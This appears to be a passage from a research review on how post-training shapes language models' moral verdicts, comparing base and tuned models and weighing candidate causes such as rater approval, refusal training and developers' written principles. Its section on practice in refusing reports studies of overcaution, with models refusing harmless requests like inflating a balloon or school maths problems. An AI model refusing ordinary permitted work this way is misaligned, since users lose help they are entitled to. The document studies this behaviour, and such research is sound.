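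Reblitz-Richardson also compared two assistants built from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The pressure effect was 2.8 points in Meta's own version and 0.1 in Tulu 3, a difference of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.7). When the prompt ordered the wrong action, the probability of that action rose by about 60 points in both models, so an insensitive test doesn't explain Tulu 3's result. Tulu 3 showed no detectable pressure effect even after the first stage of its assistant training, so whatever difference between the two training recipes is responsible takes effect early.

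It would be useful to test Tulu 3 on the dilemmas from the study by Cheung and colleagues, because the chatbot they tested had been through Meta's post-training, which may not be typical. If Tulu 3 also preferred inaction, the cause would probably be something the two post-training recipes share. Otherwise, it would more likely be something specific to Meta's recipe.

A study that records only a base model's final answers could miss a small tendency. Using the probabilities of the options, Reblitz-Richardson found a pressure effect of 1.7 points in the base version of OLMo 3 (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.2). Counting only the most probable option, on a smaller set of scenarios, gave an interval of −2.1 to 6.5, which includes zero.

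The format of the prompt also makes it harder to compare base models with chatbots. Chatbots are trained on conversations with markers that show where each turn begins, while a base model can only continue plain text. After its first stage of post-training, OLMo 3 had a gap of +3.3 points in the chat format and −1.9 in plain text, on the same 310 scenarios with nothing at stake. The same model seemed less scrupulous when acting than when judging in one format and more scrupulous in the other. The 5.2-point difference between formats is larger than any change between stages in the table.

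Prompt format complicates any comparison between a base model and a chatbot. Giving the chatbot its usual format means the two models differ in format as well as training, but with plain text it may not behave like the assistant people use. The chatbot version of Llama preferred inaction so strongly that format may not explain all of the preference, but the base model's result is harder to interpret.

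### What tuning changes inside a model

Liga and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce its moral verdicts. They used pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "mocking" in place of "comforting". They scored each phrase by the total probability of fourteen approving next words, such as "right", minus that of fourteen disapproving ones, such as "wrong".

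The researchers then ran the model on the worse phrase, but replaced the output of one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier words) with that head's output on the better phrase. The change in the score is that head's effect. Repeating this for every head gives a profile of how much each one contributes to the verdict.

Tuning barely changed these profiles. In each of the seven models, the profiles before and after tuning had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.97. The total size of the effects changed more:

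| Model | Change after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −48% |
| Gemma-2B | −13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +20% |

After tuning, the effect shrank in all four of the smallest models, while the three larger ones changed less and in different directions. A smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean a milder verdict. The effect would also shrink if tuning made all the approving and disapproving words less likely as the next word, even if the model's verdict on mocking children stayed the same. The researchers also gave the tuned models plain text, which Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest can distort their answers.

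The high correlations suggest that the mechanisms a model uses to tell better conduct from worse are mostly in place before it is trained as an assistant. But like correlations between ratings, they can stay high even if every verdict becomes harsher, because the profile can stay the same.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the arrangement of the foundations emerges in pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. It covers seven pairs of base and tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters, including three pairs that Liga and colleagues also tested. For each foundation, it averages a model's internal numbers over vignettes about that foundation and subtracts the average for other vignettes. It then tests whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation lie further in the resulting direction. This doesn't show when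 models became milder about sanctity, because a tuned model could still recognise a sanctity violation as well as its base model does while rating it as less wrong.

### Harshness, altruism and excuses

Evidence on these directions is lacking partly because base models are awkward to test. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares versions of OLMo tuned to follow instructions with versions tuned to reason, but leaves out the base models because reliable evaluation requires a model that follows instructions. A base model will rate an act if the prompt contains several rated examples, but those examples also affect which part of the scale it uses.

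Random answers would distort each comparison in a different way:

- **Harshness.** Random ratings average out near the middle of the scale, so a base model would seem harsh about minor wrongs and mild about serious ones.
- **Altruism.** A base model would choose the altruistic option half the time, about as often as people did in the problems of Cheung and colleagues, and would seem to match them perfectly.
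- **Excuses.** Its blame ratings would be about the same with and without an excuse, so it would seem to ignore excuses altogether.

If a base model isn't responding to the vignettes, post-training would seem to make it more altruistic and better at recognising excuses, even if it had only taught the model to answer the question. Comparisons of base and post-trained models on these two traits therefore need to check that the base model is responding to the vignettes.

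Dolan reports a suggestion that models may be altruistic because they are tuned to be helpful and avoid harm. This is plausible, but by Dolan's description, the fourth study covers only the preference for inaction and the tendency to answer "no", not altruism.

### Post-training is more than safety training

Even a perfect comparison between a base model and a chatbot wouldn't tell us what safety training does, because post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and write replies that people like. Measuring the two effects requires different comparisons:

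effect of post-training = lean of the assistant − lean of the base model,

effect of safety training = lean of the assistant − lean of an assistant trained in the same way without the safety data.

Suppose the lean towards inaction is 2 points in the base model, 20 in the assistant and 17 in an assistant trained without safety data. Post-training as a whole would then add 18 points, and leaving out the safety data would remove only 3 of them. Cheung and colleagues' comparison measures the overall effect of post-training, and none of the studies in this section measures the effect of leaving out safety data. Comparing Meta's Llama with Tulu 3 doesn't isolate that effect either, because their training recipes also differ in their other data, methods and chat formats.

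The second comparison can also underestimate the effect of safety training. If the ordinary examples of helpful advice are cautious too, a model might learn to prefer inaction from either set, and removing only the safety data would change little. Researchers could check this by training another version with the safety data but without the ordinary advice. They would still have to decide what counts as safety data, since a reply that tells a user to see a doctor before stopping a medicine could belong to either set.

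## What in training could push verdicts in these directions?

Raters may prefer cautious or generous replies, training to refuse requests may affect how models judge dilemmas, and the text that models first learn from may be harsher than the public. Researchers have isolated several such influences, but mostly by measuring something other than moral verdicts, such as refusals of harmless requests or opinions on immigration, so using their results to explain the four directions is partly guesswork.

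### Rater approval

Developers often use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those choices and gives every reply a score. Training then favours high-scoring replies. For two possible replies, the standard theory that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* implies

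odds after training = odds before training × e^(*k* × difference in score),

where a larger *k* lets training move the model further from its starting point.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters prefer the more cautious of two replies 60% of the time. In the usual scoring method, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model initially gave the two replies equally often and *k* is 5, the odds in favor of the cautious reply become 7.6 to 1, so the model gives it 88% of the time.

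Raters might well favour caution, since people have an omission bias too. They might also favour generous advice, because raters give up nothing when somebody else is told to donate. Training on rater approval should therefore push verdicts towards inaction and altruism. It should make models more lenient, not harsher, when the user is the wrongdoer, since people like to hear that they were right.

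Comparing replies is also a poor way to catch an inconsistency. One rater may approve of advice not to arrange an operation and another of advice not to cancel it, without either seeing both answers. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of replies are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". He also mentioned a study in which people rated models' advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's.

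The best evidence on when models' values change suggests that training on example replies changes them more than training on ratings does. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on eleven contested topics. When a small Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Later training on preferred and rejected replies usually changed the answers much less, and Bhatia and colleagues call those changes minimal, although one method raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points.

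They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected replies expressed almost the same values. When they built pairs that differed in values, the same kind of training did change the model's views. Two replies to a dilemma could easily differ in values, if one advised acting and the other didn't. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by GPT-4 rather than by people, so the experiment also isn't a direct test of human approval.

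*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compares the moral reasoning of four models before and after training on preferred and rejected replies. After training, the three larger models reasoned more from rules, and the smallest reasoned more from consequences. All four became more inclined to save the larger group. Following a rule often means not acting, but saving more people often requires acting, so these changes could strengthen or weaken a model's preference for inaction.

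Raters don't always reward caution. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), people rating the choices of a simulated self-driving car rewarded apparent heroism over the best outcome. The paper reports that this preference carried over to the trained system. But the system wasn't a language model, and it defaulted to swerving left, which makes it hard to tell what it had learned from the ratings.

### Practice in refusing

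Safety training usually includes examples in which the model declines a harmful request, and these can make it decline harmless requests too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated which part of the examples is responsible. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals, varying only how the refusals were written. They then tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share of these questions that two of the models answered.

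| Refusals in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock apology, then a reason | 39% | 49% |
| Stock apology only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |

A Llama model trained with the stock apology refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Without the apology, the models still refused at least 94% of the harmful requests. When the reasons named the specific danger, Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions, compared with 66% when the reasons were general. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock apology teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of what the user wants.

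In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the innocent parts of a harmful request can trigger a refusal. They rewrote harmful training requests to be harmless, for example by changing a question about breaking into a filing cabinet into one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 4% of the rewritten requests before it was trained on refusals. After training in which refusals carried a fifth of the weight, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of the loosest paraphrases.

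In another of their tests, the model refused 96% of school maths problems, although its training included about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Replacing those instructions with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones cut the refusal rate to 1%. This is an extreme case from a small experiment that counted refusals by keyword search, but it shows how far refusing can spread when the harmless examples don't resemble the harmful ones.

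Dilemmas about killing or stealing contain many of the same alarming words. If the habit carried over to these dilemmas, a model would say "no" too often, condemn acts because they sound bad, and give too little weight to a good purpose, as in the balloon example. But a habit of saying "no" wouldn't explain the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues still found in balanced questions.

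If models learn from refusals that not acting is the safe choice, that broader habit could explain the bias. *CORDA* (2026) similarly suggests that safety training teaches models to avoid harm automatically instead of judging flexibly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Practice in refusing is unlikely to determine the size of the bias by itself, though, because Lee and colleagues found less bias in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family, which probably had similar safety training.

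Some evidence also suggests that refusals and verdicts depend on different processes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the internal signal behind refusals responds to a narrow sense of harm and barely overlaps with the signals that track right and wrong more broadly. This makes it less likely that training models to refuse also changes their verdicts, but the causal test covered only one model.

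### Developers' written principles

Some developers write down how their models should behave and use the document in training. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists faults to avoid, including lecturing or moralising when nobody asked, adding needless caveats, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Anthropic also states there that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI similarly told models to assume good intentions and never to be preachy when they refuse.

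These instructions should make models less harsh towards users and more willing to consider their circumstances. The effect on ratings of wrongness is less certain, because the instructions mostly concern criticism that users didn't ask for. A model could avoid lecturing users about white lies and still rate one as very wrong when a researcher asks.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution could encourage inaction in some dilemmas. Anthropic treats the downsides of not helping as a reason to answer requests, but it also wants Claude to be unusually cautious about its own high-stakes actions and, for now, to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. If Claude applied the same caution when advising people, it would lean towards inaction in dilemmas like the whistleblowing one that Cheung and colleagues used. The constitution can't explain their results, however, because the models they tested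 came out in 2024.

Written principles that tell a model to be ethical may also make it harsher than intended, unless other instructions counteract this. When Anthropic described an earlier constitution in 2023, it reported that models trained on its principles sometimes became judgmental, and that it had added principles asking for more proportionate responses. This was a developer's informal observation, with no human baseline.

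### Labels that record features instead of judgments

Developers also train automatic judges to decide whether something breaks a rule. An obvious way to get the training labels is to ask people whether each item has the features the rule forbids. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this labels more items as violations than asking people whether each item breaks the rule.

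The researchers invented four rules, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and comments on a forum. Each rule forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They used 2,000 images or short texts per rule. For each item, twenty people said which features were present without seeing the rule, and another twenty read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Since any one of the features was enough to break the rule, the two groups should have found about the same number of violations.

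The group that recorded features found more violations in all four cases. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling people what the features were for didn't remove the gap. Asking about the features before the violation, or asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference. Perhaps, when a case is doubtful, people are more willing to call a meal sugary than to accuse somebody of breaking a rule.

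A judge trained on feature labels learns this extra severity. Suppose 55% of people say that a meal is high in sugar, but only 40% say that it breaks the rule. Suppose also that the judge reports a violation whenever it predicts that a majority would find one. It will report this meal if it was trained on the feature labels, but not if it was trained on the judgments about the rule. For a plate of doughnuts, the figures might be 98% and 95%, so the judge would report it either way. The extra severity therefore falls mainly on borderline cases, which broadly fits the claim about minor wrongs.

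Balagopalan and colleagues confirmed the general effect by training image and text classifiers on both kinds of label. In all four cases, the classifiers trained on feature labels wrongly flagged violations more often. They lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the labels had been noise.

A list of features also leaves out excuses unless somebody thinks to include them. A judge trained on the label "large dog" would report a guide dog, while a person applying the rule might make an exception. Training on feature labels should therefore lead models to give excuses less weight, though the experiment didn't include any excuses.

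It is unclear how much of this applies to chat models. An automatic judge can influence a chat model by scoring its replies during training, but that might only make the model careful about its own words without making it judge other people's conduct more harshly.

Even a modest excess of severe examples could have a large effect, because training can exaggerate an imbalance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, varying the share of examples with one group's answer from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority view by more than its share of the examples. Reasoning before answering removed most of this exaggeration. Smaller models trained on these models' answers to other tasks also picked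 up their preferences, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A model could therefore pick up another model's moral leanings without training on any biased moral examples.

### Pretraining text

People write about some wrongs more than others, and those who are angry may write the most. Suppose a hundred people see someone jump a queue. Twenty are furious, and 10% of them post about it. The other eighty don't mind, and only 1% of them post. On average, that gives 2 angry posts and 0.8 tolerant ones, so 71% of the posts condemn an act that only 20% of the witnesses minded. The distortion is much smaller for a serious crime. If 95 of the hundred are furious, more than 99% of the posts will be angry.

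A model that learned from such posts would be too harsh about minor wrongs even before post-training. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* gives this general support by arguing that models reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text and amplify its biases. However, it doesn't discuss harshness, and the queue figures are invented. The idea also fits poorly with Kirgis's finding that most models are milder than people about sanctity violations, since people presumably write about such violations mainly to condemn them.

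Pretraining text might encourage altruism too, because people praise generosity in writing more than they practise it. Pretraining is a less likely source of the preference for inaction, because Cheung and colleagues didn't find that preference in the base version of Llama 3.1.

There is good evidence that some differences in values begin in pretraining and survive later training. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In earlier work, a Llama reward model gave "Freedom" the highest score as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is, while a Gemma one gave "Love" the highest score.

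The gap narrowed during about the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. These reward models were built from models already trained to follow instructions, but the pretrained versions showed the same difference. The assistant therefore learns from human ratings through a reward model that already had leanings before it was trained on them.

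Training examples given after pretraining can still change a model's choices a great deal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one trained on self-interested choices and the other on moral ones. Each kept a stable pattern of choices in new settings. Developers can evidently increase or reduce any generosity a model gets from pretraining.

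### Which causes fit which directions?

In the table, "predicted" means the cause should push verdicts in that direction, even if nobody has confirmed that it does. "Contradicted" means the cause should push the other way or the available evidence is against it. "Untested" means there is no clear prediction and no relevant experiment.

| Possible cause | Harsher on minor or harmless wrongs | Prefers inaction | More altruistic | Less weight on excuses and circumstances |
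|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approval | Contradicted if the user did it, otherwise untested | Predicted | Predicted | Untested |
| Practice in refusing | Predicted | Predicted if "no" means inaction | Untested | Predicted |
| Written principles | Contradicted | Predicted for high-stakes acts | Untested | Contradicted |
| Feature labels | Predicted | Untested | Untested | Predicted |
| Pretraining text | Predicted | Contradicted in Llama 3.1 | Predicted | Untested |

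Hosseini and colleagues found that their models gave ignorance more weight than people did, which counts against the two "predicted" entries for excuses.

Experiments have isolated the effects of some parts of training, but none compared a model's moral verdicts with people's. Those on feature labels used small classifiers that judged clothes, meals, dogs and comments. Those on the wording of refusals used base language models and measured how often the models refused. Others separated the effect of a reward model's starting point from that of the ratings it learns, and the effect of example replies from that of preference training, but they measured favourite words and political opinions. For written principles, the only evidence here is Anthropic's own observation from 2023.
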